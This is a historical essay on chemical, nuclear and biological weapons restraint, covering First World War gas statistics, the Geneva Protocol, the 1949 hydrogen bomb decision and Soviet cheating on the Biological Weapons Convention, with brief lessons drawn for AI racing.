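Fitzgerald's totals of 1.3 million casualties and 90,000 deaths imply a death rate of 7%. Augustin Prentiss, another officer of the Chemical Warfare Service, published a lower figure of 4.3% in 1937. That figure fits the totals only if Russia is left out. Prentiss estimated that gas injured about 475,000 Russians and killed 56,000 of them, or 12%. Historians dispute the Russian numbers, but nobody doubts that Russian soldiers went without good masks for much longer. The death rate also depended on the type of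 gas, with phosgene killing a larger share of its victims than chlorine, according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a 2025 review.

So the 2% is roughly right for well-equipped soldiers facing mainly mustard gas. It says little about anyone without a mask.

### Injury, fear and extra deaths

Fries judged how humane a weapon was by its death rate alone. In 1928 Harry Gilchrist, who ran the medical side of the American gas service, proposed a better test that added the degree of suffering at the time of injury and the permanent after-effects. The sources disagree widely on after-effects. Haldane reckoned that mustard gas left one British casualty in 200 permanently unfit, while Mattox puts permanent disability at about 12% across all gases and armies. Haldane was also writing only seven years after the war, and some victims developed complications up to 40 years after exposure, according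 to *A 39 Year mortality study of survivors exposed to sulfur mustard agent*. Mustard gas is now a recognised human carcinogen, a risk Haldane dismissed as rumour.

Battle statistics also leave out the people who made the gas. At one British plant that filled gas shells, the work injured or sickened the entire workforce. Edgewood, the main American factory, had 925 casualties in seven months, three of them fatal.

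The fear gas caused is harder to measure. Gas enraged soldiers who had grown used to seeing shells tear men apart. Ernest Shepard, a British sergeant-major, wrote that his men had "died like rats in a trap", and that his regiment would take no more prisoners. Fitzgerald tells of an American machine-gun platoon that came to an aid station bent double and vomiting because somebody had wrongly shouted that a shell had gassed their food. Haldane blamed such terror on ignorance and thought education would cure it. Training did help, but a masked soldier could hardly see, work or breathe properly, and he might have to wear the mask for hours.

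Even a perfect count would not settle whether gas was humane, because it would not show whether gas replaced deadlier weapons or was used in addition to them. Suppose shells hit 100 men and kill 24. The enemy then adds gas, which injures 40 more and kills one. The death rate among casualties falls from 24% to 18%, although the number of deaths rises from 24 to 25.

Armies mostly used gas alongside their other weapons rather than in place of them. Gas shells did replace some explosive ones, since a gun could fire only one or the other at a time, and by the armistice they made up about half of Germany's artillery ammunition and a fifth of America's. But commanders valued gas largely because it made their other weapons more effective. The German high command first saw it as a way to drive men out of their trenches and into ordinary fire. Later both sides used it to slow enemy gunners by forcing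 them to work in masks. Haldane's own battle plan included a barrage of high explosive. The armies used some two million tons of high explosive during the war, about sixteen times the weight of all the gas they produced.

Haldane's argument also depended on future gases resembling the old ones. He thought this likely, since chemists already knew most simple, volatile compounds and a good respirator would stop the heavier ones. In 1936 a German chemist looking for insecticides discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. Tabun can kill through the skin as well as the lungs, so the low death rate from earlier gases could not be assumed for later ones.

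### Gas did not shorten the war

The prediction that gas would end the war quickly was fairly tested and proved wrong. The war lasted another three and a half years after the first chlorine cloud, while both sides kept introducing new gases.

Surprise gave a large advantage, but it never lasted. The British had some protection against chlorine within three weeks of Ypres. That September they released 150 tons of it at Loos on a nearly windless morning, but did not break through. Their own gas caused 2,639 British casualties over the first three days, though only seven deaths. When Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917, it caused more than 14,000 British casualties in three weeks. By mid-1918 the French and Americans were using it too. Mustard gas also lingered, so the side that fired it could not safely occupy the ground. In April 1918 German troops had orders to stay out of Armentières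 for two weeks because their own shells had contaminated it.

Haldane answered that no army had yet had enough mustard gas to try his tactics, and that fear of the coming British supply had helped persuade Germany to accept the armistice. That fear may have helped a little, but Germany was by then losing on the battlefield and its allies had collapsed. Fries thought that enough German mustard gas in the Argonne might have stopped the American advance and prolonged the war into 1919. His view better fits how armies used mustard gas, which suited defenders well.

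### The Geneva Protocol

Governments tried again to ban gas at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. Their military experts thought it was impossible to ban research and impractical to ban manufacture, because industry needed many of the same chemicals. The American delegation, backed by public opinion, insisted on banning the use of gas. The resulting treaty never came into force because France disliked its clauses on submarines and refused to ratify it.

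The ban that lasted came out of a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade, where the United States proposed to stop exports of poison gas. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, shows that the delegates considered the backfire argument themselves. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would be unable to retaliate against a neighbour that had one. General de Marinis of Italy said that an export ban without a ban on use would give the producers a disproportionate advantage. Admiral de Souza e Silva of Brazil pointed out that a powerful country outside the agreement would leave its members at a dangerous disadvantage, and everybody knew that Soviet Russia was absent.

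The delegates banned the use of gas in war but left countries free to develop, make and store it. At Poland's urging they also banned bacteriological warfare, and a 1972 treaty later prohibited even the possession of biological weapons. Parties to the protocol were bound only "as between themselves". Many added reservations freeing them to use gas against countries outside the agreement, or against an enemy who broke it or whose allies did. In practice the protocol became a promise not to use gas first. It had no inspectors, but an army would hardly need them to know it had been attacked with gas.

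This weakens the objection that a ban disarms only the states that obey it. A state could sign the protocol, keep its gas, and retaliate in kind if another state broke it. But the protocol did little for a country that had no gas to retaliate with.

Italy had already ratified the protocol when it invaded Ethiopia in 1935, ten years after General de Marinis's speech, and its aircraft sprayed and bombed Ethiopian soldiers and civilians with mustard gas. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, and few of their people had masks, so Haldane's figure of one death in forty did not apply to them. The ruthless side clearly gained from gas in these wars, but it is much less clear that it gained from the ban. Without the protocol, Ethiopia, which had no chemical industry, would still have had no gas in 1935, and Italy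 would have had one less reason to hesitate.

### Why the European armies held back, 1939–45

The main European powers entered the Second World War with gas in store and built up enormous stocks during the war. Apart from a few local and disputed incidents, they never used it against each other in battle, even though the ban on gas had no means of enforcement and they broke almost every other rule of war.

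Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. Japan used gas against the Chinese but hardly ever against the Americans, who had promised to retaliate with gas. Germany had thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies lacked, but German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents too. If retaliation was what mattered, then Fries was right that a country should keep the ability to retaliate, and giving up gas while an enemy kept it would have been dangerous. But he was wrong to oppose a promise not to use it first, since the Allies made that promise and still deterred Germany.

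Soldiers also had practical reasons to avoid using gas. Mattox lists its dependence on the weather, the danger and difficulty of handling it, and the ease with which masks reduce its effect. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it because it would not be decisive, would hinder the Allied armies in France and would invite gas attacks on Britain. If gas was not worth the trouble, neither side had much to lose by obeying the ban or much to gain by breaking it. But gas would then be a poor guide to weapons that can decide a war.

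Armies used gas in Ethiopia and China against people who had neither gas nor masks, but during the Second World War they did not use it in battle against European opponents who had both. This contrast alone cannot show whether having gas or having masks did more to protect those opponents.

Moral revulsion cannot explain German restraint, since the same government was murdering people with gas in its extermination camps. The norm against gas probably worked less directly, by influencing what armies did in peacetime. Haldane complained that the British army had stopped training every soldier in gas defence around 1922, and Fitzgerald notes that the major powers sharply reduced their chemical programmes between the wars. When war began in 1939, few generals had plans that depended on gas, and Britain and Germany exchanged assurances that they would observe the protocol. A complete ban on gas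 was also a clear limit that neither side could break by accident.

The best evidence that the norm itself had some effect comes from the United States, which had signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised that America would not use gas unless its enemies used it first. The United States kept that promise through the island battles of 1945, when Japan had almost no means of striking American cities with gas in return. To the extent that the norm was responsible, it restrained a country with little to fear. The threat of retaliation and the protection of gas masks did more to restrain ruthless countries, and the protocol permitted both.

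## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1955

Armies could do without gas because it was rarely decisive, but an atomic bomb might decide a war. The physicists who first took the idea seriously feared that Germany would get one before anyone else.

### The German threat

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany in 1933, saw that if each split atom released neutrons that split others, the reaction could spread through a mass of uranium and cause an enormous explosion. His experiments in New York early in 1939 suggested that this could happen. That August he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt. The letter reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official named von Weizsäcker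 was attached to a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American work on uranium.

This was weak evidence of a bomb project but good evidence that Germany could start one. It had the discovery, the uranium, a strong chemical industry and some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and its army began a uranium project in 1939. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), writing from the American project's Chicago laboratory, said the main motive for the project had been the knowledge that German scientists were working on the weapon and that their government would use it without scruple. So it was reasonable in 1939 to assume that a rival would build the bomb, but nobody on the Allied side knew how hard Germany was trying.

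Germany soon scaled back its effort to build a bomb. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and it handed most of the research to civilians. In June, Heisenberg and others told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years. Speer offered generous support, but by the autumn he had given up on a bomb and kept only a small project to build a reactor, which never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In the same months the US Army took charge of the American work and turned it into the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion.

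British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to FAS (1994), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. They seem to have made no great effort to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept the information that reached them. The Americans found out for themselves in late 1944 through Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe in search of German nuclear scientists and their papers. In Strasbourg, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read documents left behind by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the young man mentioned in Einstein's letter, and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one.

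Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, then resigned. He had joined so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay on leaving the project, he recalls that his unease began in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed another nine months because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, he said in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

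Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, because almost everybody else stayed. When he asked colleagues why, most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these people were a minority and that most scientists on the project were content to leave such questions to others. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had another reason. According to FAS, he believed that the public would understand the bomb well enough to avoid a later nuclear war only if it was used on Japan.

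Hitler would almost certainly not have had a bomb even if the Allies had held back in 1939. They could not have known this, and the consequences of being wrong were so serious that starting the project was a sensible precaution. It is harder to defend how little the decision to continue depended on later news from Germany. The project began out of fear of a rival, but by the time the rival turned out not to exist, it had acquired other purposes. A developer who promises to race only while a rival is racing needs someone to keep checking on the rival and someone with the authority to stop the work. The same applies to people who rely on current estimates of China's AI progress.

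### The race with the Soviet Union

Franck's committee of seven, which included Szilárd, finished its report in June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered. The members advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning and suggested demonstrating it on a desert or a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. They argued that secrecy could not protect America for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts and no country could monopolize the world's uranium. Without an international agreement, they warned, a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after America first demonstrated the bomb. Other countries might take three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even.

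The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test, so the shorter forecast was nearly exact. The longer forecast was too pessimistic about numbers, since by later estimates the Soviet stockpile in 1955 was still less than a tenth the size of the American one.

Franck and colleagues also wrote that even if an agreement was hopeless, America should delay the start of the race and build up its lead while other countries were still guessing, without knowing that "the thing does work". Demonstrating a new weapon shows rivals that their money and effort will not be wasted.

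Soviet physicists understood the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940, and Soviet spies were reporting on the Allied work from 1941, but Stalin gave the bomb the highest priority only after Hiroshima. He wanted to counter American nuclear power, according to the American Institute of Physics history *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Its builders owed a good deal to spies at Los Alamos, who historians often guess saved them a year or two. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb eventually even if America had never built one, but he would have started his all-out effort later and had no design to copy.

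Soviet leaders then greatly overestimated the American effort to build a more powerful bomb, much as Szilárd had overestimated Germany's effort in 1942. In October 1945 the London *Times* reported a physicist's claim that a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those used on Japan could now be built. The report unnerved the directors of the Soviet project, according to Physics Today, and the secret police sent a physicist to question Niels Bohr about it. In the spring of 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed account of American ideas for such a weapon. Soviet leaders took it as proof of an intensive American effort and strengthened their own, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. In fact the American work had never had a very high priority.

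The Americans knew very little about the Soviet project in the late 1940s, and their estimates of when it would produce a bomb differed widely (Holloway 1996). At the end of the war, most atomic scientists had guessed it would take four or five years. Many officials had forgotten this or never heard it, and the 1949 test shocked them.

### The advice of October 1949

One proposed response to the Soviet test was a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms. Its power has no natural limit because the designer can keep adding fuel. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, had pressed for a hydrogen bomb for years.

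The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October 1949 under Oppenheimer's chairmanship. None of them would endorse the proposal, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) did support other work on nuclear weapons. It recommended studying how to make more fission material, stepping up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and developing a "booster", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient.

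Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed the majority opinion. They wrote that the only reason to have such a bomb would be to devastate a vast area, which would mean slaughtering civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They wanted America to promise, unilaterally and unconditionally, not to build it, and saw a chance to limit war by example. They doubted that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within ten years. Even if it did, they argued, an American Super would not have deterred it from building one, and America could answer an attack with its large stock of atomic bombs.

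Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority opinion, which condemned the hydrogen bomb more harshly than the majority did and went further toward coordinated restraint. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Like the ban on gas, the pledge would not have depended on inspectors, because Fermi and Rabi thought a country that cheated would need to test its bomb and that others would very probably detect the test. They also counted on the stockpile of atomic bombs for retaliation if a country broke the pledge.

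At the 1954 hearing that ended his access to secret work, Oppenheimer was asked how far this opposition went. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that he agreed the majority opinion opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort, but said he and his colleagues had told the commission that their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

### The case for going ahead

Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, replied with a plain statement of the premise about rivals. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the weapon was probably feasible, that the Soviets could make it, and that they might be close to finishing if they had started some years earlier. He wrote that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. He also warned that the Kremlin would not believe a promise of restraint, and that if America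 dropped the promise during a crisis, the change could look like a declaration of hostile intent.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and said American restraint would not stop anyone else from building one. Neither they nor Strauss offered evidence of a Soviet project. They argued from what the rival was able to build, as Szilárd had in 1939. This time they were right, because two Soviet teams had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948.

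The most thorough reply came from Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. In a letter to President Truman, he accused the advisers of contradicting themselves by arguing both that the Super was so much worse than an atomic bomb that nobody should build it and that atomic bombs were an adequate answer to it. He calculated that it would take about 23 fission bombs to destroy the 150 square miles that one Super could, and about 143 to destroy 1,000 square miles.

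But McMahon's own figures suggest that a far more destructive weapon is not needed for retaliation if the existing ones are already enough to ruin the enemy. He put the area of Moscow at about 120 square miles and Leningrad at about 110, and conceded that only two or three Soviet cities were large enough to suit the hydrogen bomb. At his rate, about 35 fission bombs would have destroyed both Moscow and Leningrad. According to figures declassified since, America had about 170 fission bombs in 1949 and about 1,200 by 1953.

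His argument about the pledge was stronger. He wrote that detecting a Soviet test would be little use if America was by then so far behind that the Soviets would get the weapon first. The central question about unilateral restraint is whether a country that holds back can still catch up after it discovers cheating.

Teller expected the Soviets to move fast because he thought the hydrogen bomb was not especially hard to invent. He argued this in a secret 1952 exchange with the physicist Hans Bethe, which *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) reprints in part. Bethe believed that Teller's 1951 breakthrough had been largely accidental. He thought the Soviets were wasting their time if they were following the ideas Fuchs could have given them in 1946, and that a public American effort would only push them harder. Teller answered that his breakthrough was a fairly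 small change to ideas already known in 1946, so the Soviets might be well ahead.

On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). He was more cautious in his instructions to David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, asking the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and to set the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department (President's Secretary's Files, Papers of Harry S Truman). A few days later Britain announced that Fuchs had confessed to spying, which made a Soviet lead seem much more likely.

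### What each side tested

Truman had ordered a weapon that nobody knew how to build. In the design Teller had favoured since the war, a fission bomb would ignite one end of a tube of fusion fuel, which would then burn along its length. In 1950, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam showed that this would not work. In the spring of 1951, Ulam and Teller found a design that worked. A fission bomb explodes at one end of a heavy case. Its radiation reflects off the walls and squeezes a separate capsule of fusion fuel to many times its normal density before the fuel ignites.

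| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | Soviet Union | First atomic bomb | about 20 kilotons | Fission |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | over 10 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen device, too heavy to be a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Fission |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer cake" | 400 kilotons | Single-stage, about a fifth of its energy from fusion |
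| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen bomb |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen bomb |

Andrei Sakharov's "layer cake" had shells of uranium and fusion fuel that ordinary explosives squeezed together. Soviet leaders called it a hydrogen bomb, and many Americans concluded that the Soviets had been only about ten months behind. In *Sakharov's H-bomb*, Bethe (1990) argued that the fair comparison was between two-stage bombs, which makes the gap three years.

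Going fast also caused harm. Bravo's makers expected a yield of four to six megatons, according to a 1954 press report cited in *Experiment in Annihilation*. Its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

### York's alternative worlds

Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, later tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York (1975) assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and carried on, the response predicted in the backfire argument. He also assumed that America would have followed the rest of the advice and improved its fission bombs.

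Up to August 1953 his two worlds are the same. The Soviets test their "layer cake" bomb on schedule, but America already has King, a fission bomb of about the same power. American scientists learn from the fallout that the Soviet bomb used some fusion, and the government starts a crash programme.

In what York called the worst plausible world, the Soviets would still have tested their two-stage bomb in November 1955, as they really did. If the American programme had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have tested its own in April 1956. York thought it would probably have gone faster, thanks to better computers, booster experiments and the theoretical work done in the meantime, and might have finished by September 1955. The American test would therefore have come between two months before the Soviet one and five months after it. York thought a five-month delay would hardly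 have mattered, since it usually takes several years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons, and America had more factories for making them.

York thought that without the American Mike test of 1952, which proved that a far bigger explosion was possible and left fallout to study, the Soviets would most probably not have tested a bomb that powerful until 1957 or 1958. The United States would still have tested first, even after waiting. York also thought a better outcome was possible. Both countries might have reached the idea so late that President Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, could have agreed not to build the weapon. He put the chance of this at much less than even but thought it was worth a small risk.

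Soviet documents released since then weaken the more reassuring of his two main worlds. Wellerstein and Geist show that Soviet designers probably arrived at the two-stage bomb through their own work on the layer cake, and that even afterwards they were unsure whether American bombs used the same principle. So they can't have learned much from Mike's fallout. But the test did alarm Soviet leaders. A month later, according to Physics Today, Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet project, ordered his scientists to "marshal every effort". He was referring to the layer cake, which they were already building.

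York's worst plausible world also needs correcting. Wellerstein and Geist report that by August 1955 the Soviets had an enlarged layer cake ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. They abandoned it only because the two-stage bomb was so much better. Without the two-stage bomb, they could still have had a megaton weapon three months before York's date, which would have left America up to eight months behind. However, the enlarged layer cake used so much scarce material that they could not have made many.

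York also assumed that Americans would still have had the crucial idea on schedule. If Bethe was right that it was a lucky accident, they might not have. If the programme that began in August 1953 had needed the full five years the committee allowed for, America would have tested its bomb in August 1958, nearly three years after the Soviets. But the Soviets found the same idea independently within three years of Teller and Ulam, which suggests that Teller was right that it was not so hard to find. That makes a long delay unlikely for either country.

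Even a three-year delay would not have left America defenceless. By 1955 it had about 2,400 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200, again by later estimates. York's safety margin was only a few months when measured by the dates of the first tests, but very large when measured by the weapons available for retaliation. He was probably right that waiting would not have been a disaster, but his argument depends on that stockpile and wouldn't work for a technology in which a lead of a few months was enough to disarm the other side.

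### Sakharov's testimony

Sakharov later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. He came to agree with Teller, though he had no reason to flatter American hawks. In a 1989 passage that Gorelik quotes, he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and would not have given it up under any circumstances. They would have seen an American halt, temporary or permanent, as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness. Either way, they would have avoided the trap and tried to "immediately use the stupidity of the enemy".

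The dates support Sakharov's account, since the Soviet push for a hydrogen bomb began in June 1948, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision. Sakharov was an expert on the weapons but not a member of Stalin's circle, so he was inferring what the leaders would have thought. Still, he knew the system from the inside, and his account is strong evidence against the majority's hope that an American example would influence Stalin. It also counts against a simple pledge of the kind Fermi and Rabi wanted.

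It weakens York's argument much less, because he assumed from the start that the Soviets would carry on regardless. If they were already working as hard as they could, American restraint would not have made them work faster. They could have exploited a lead, but York argues that it would have been short and of little value.

Sakharov's testimony also does not cover the whole period. Stalin died in March 1953 and his successors arrested Beria that June, more than two years before the Soviet Union had a two-stage bomb. Nobody knows how the new leaders would have answered an American offer. In 1952 a State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer urged the government not to hold the Mike test, but it took place as planned. An essayist in The New York Review of Books points out that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the bomb, and believes they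 may have missed a real opportunity for arms control.

Truman had promised to continue work on the hydrogen bomb only until there was a plan for international control. America then led in two-stage bombs for three years and used the time to test bigger and more practical ones. The race-to-safety argument, however, depends on the leader using its lead for safety.

### Whether the bomb kept the peace

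Many people believe that nuclear weapons have since been justified because they prevented a third world war. Winston Churchill suggested in the 1950s that safety might prove "the sturdy child of terror". The most powerful states have not fought each other directly since 1945, unless one counts the fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea. They had many occasions to do so, including crises over Berlin and Cuba. The explanation is that leaders know beforehand that a war would destroy their own countries, as Alfred Nobel had hoped they would.

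The argument is plausible, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports it, since American and Soviet leaders were visibly frightened and both made concessions. But there are other explanations for the peace. The countries that had fought the Second World War remembered it, and the Soviet Union had already gained most of what it wanted in Europe. AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes Sakharov as saying that the nuclear balance may have helped to prevent a war, "but I am not at all sure of this". He was more troubled by how unstable the balance was.

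Several Cold War incidents could have led to a nuclear explosion or a nuclear war. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. In October 1962 American ships were harassing a Soviet submarine near Cuba. Its captain reportedly wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer talked him out of it. In November 1979 a training exercise run on American warning computers made them show a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

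Some people conclude from these incidents that the safeguards worked every time, while others conclude that the peace depended on luck. Both can be partly right, and it is difficult to say how close any of the incidents came to causing a war.

The peace doesn't settle the question either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without nuclear weapons a great-power war would have had a 2% chance of starting each year and would have killed 50 million people. With nuclear weapons the chance is lower, but a war would kill 500 million.

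| Invented case | Chance of war each year | Chance of 81 years of peace | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | 2% | 19% | 1 million |
| Nuclear weapons, very reliable deterrence | 0.1% | 92% | 500,000 |
| Nuclear weapons, less reliable deterrence | 0.5% | 67% | 2.5 million |

Eighty-one years without such a war are some evidence that the weapons made war less likely, because so long a peace is three to five times as probable with them as without them. But the weapons halve the average number of deaths if deterrence is very reliable and more than double it if deterrence is less reliable. The long peace is only weak evidence for the first case, since it is about 1.4 times as probable there as in the second.

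Even if nuclear deterrence kept the peace, that would not show Truman was right about the hydrogen bomb. Fission bombs could already destroy Moscow or New York, and America and the Soviet Union both had them before either had a hydrogen bomb. Such deterrence also depends on each side being able to ruin the other, whereas McMahon wanted the hydrogen bomb so that America could win.

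## The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969–1992

President Nixon ended the American programme to make biological weapons in November 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and secretly built the largest such programme any country has ever had. Among the older weapons, this is the strongest case for the backfire argument, because the Soviet Union is known to have cheated after America held back. The argument over the hydrogen bomb, twenty years earlier, depended on guesses about what Soviet leaders would have done if America had held back.

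### Nixon's reasons

The United States had worked on biological weapons since 1943, and by the late 1960s its scientists were studying 22 microorganisms. On 25 November 1969, after a six-month review, President Nixon announced that the country would never use such weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. He cited the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

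The review had found that biological weapons gave America no compelling military advantage. Anthrax takes one to five days to make anyone ill, so it cannot stop an attack in progress, and a change of wind can carry it back to the side that released it. America could also use its nuclear weapons to deter or answer a germ attack.

American planners also feared the spread of a cheap "poor man's atomic bomb", the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker argues in *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. Secret trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. On this account, Nixon was sending other governments a misleading message that the weapons were not worth the effort. This seems to contradict the administration's policy review, but both views can be right, because germs added little to the power of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads but might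 have been the most powerful weapon a poor country could get. Nixon was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam, so he had political reasons to give up a weapon he didn't need.

Nixon hoped other countries would follow. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, he spoke of "the examples that we set today" and backed a British treaty proposal that only Canada had supported until then.

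### A treaty without inspectors

Britain wanted to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then worked out the final wording with the United States. Leitenberg, who co-wrote the main history of the subject, told Congress in 2014 that the two governments had cut a ban on research and provisions for site inspections from the British draft (*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, make, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons.

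Work on germ weapons can easily go unnoticed, unlike a gas attack or a hydrogen bomb test. Scientists can develop the weapons indoors, and the tanks that grow the bacteria may look much like those in a vaccine factory. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Soviet Union's large civilian industry, which used microbes to make drugs and food supplements, provided excellent cover.

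### Biopreparat

Leitenberg dates the decision to expand the Soviet programme to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but answered to an army directorate. The whole programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At its height it employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history.

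The Soviet programme mainly aimed to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier and more resistant to drugs. Its scientists produced anthrax that several antibiotics could not kill, and plague bacteria that standard tests missed until the disease was far advanced, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Seven or eight factories were ready to begin making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. But in 1990 the weapons in stock still contained strains that had not been genetically modified.

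### The leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on infected meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and a list of families who had received compensation. They documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 people, and 60 of those lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the laboratory. Five of the victims who lived and worked far from the strip had attended army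 reserve classes inside it, beginning on 2 April. Livestock died in six villages further along the same line, the farthest about 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and seldom did so again that month.

The Meselson study makes it hard to believe Alibek's claim that hundreds of thousands of people might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. About 1–2% of the workers at a ceramics factory in the path of the spores fell ill. If the same share of the whole city had fallen ill, there would have been 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and a narrow plume could not have reached everyone.

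American agencies suspected the laboratory almost from the start, but they couldn't prove it. Matthew Meselson recalled in Statecraft's *How to catch a lab leak* that he found the Soviet story about tainted meat plausible in 1980. New cases had appeared for six weeks, but according to the textbooks anthrax took about a week to develop, so a single cloud of spores seemed unlikely to be the cause. When Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States in 1988, he and several colleagues still thought it plausible, though they wanted more evidence. Other governments had no right to inspect, so they could only argue about the symptoms.

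### How the secret came out

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet biological weapons laboratory, defected to Britain. He revealed that the Soviet programme was ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In March 1990 Britain and the United States demanded that the Soviet Union close the programme, and their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as fifteen more times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

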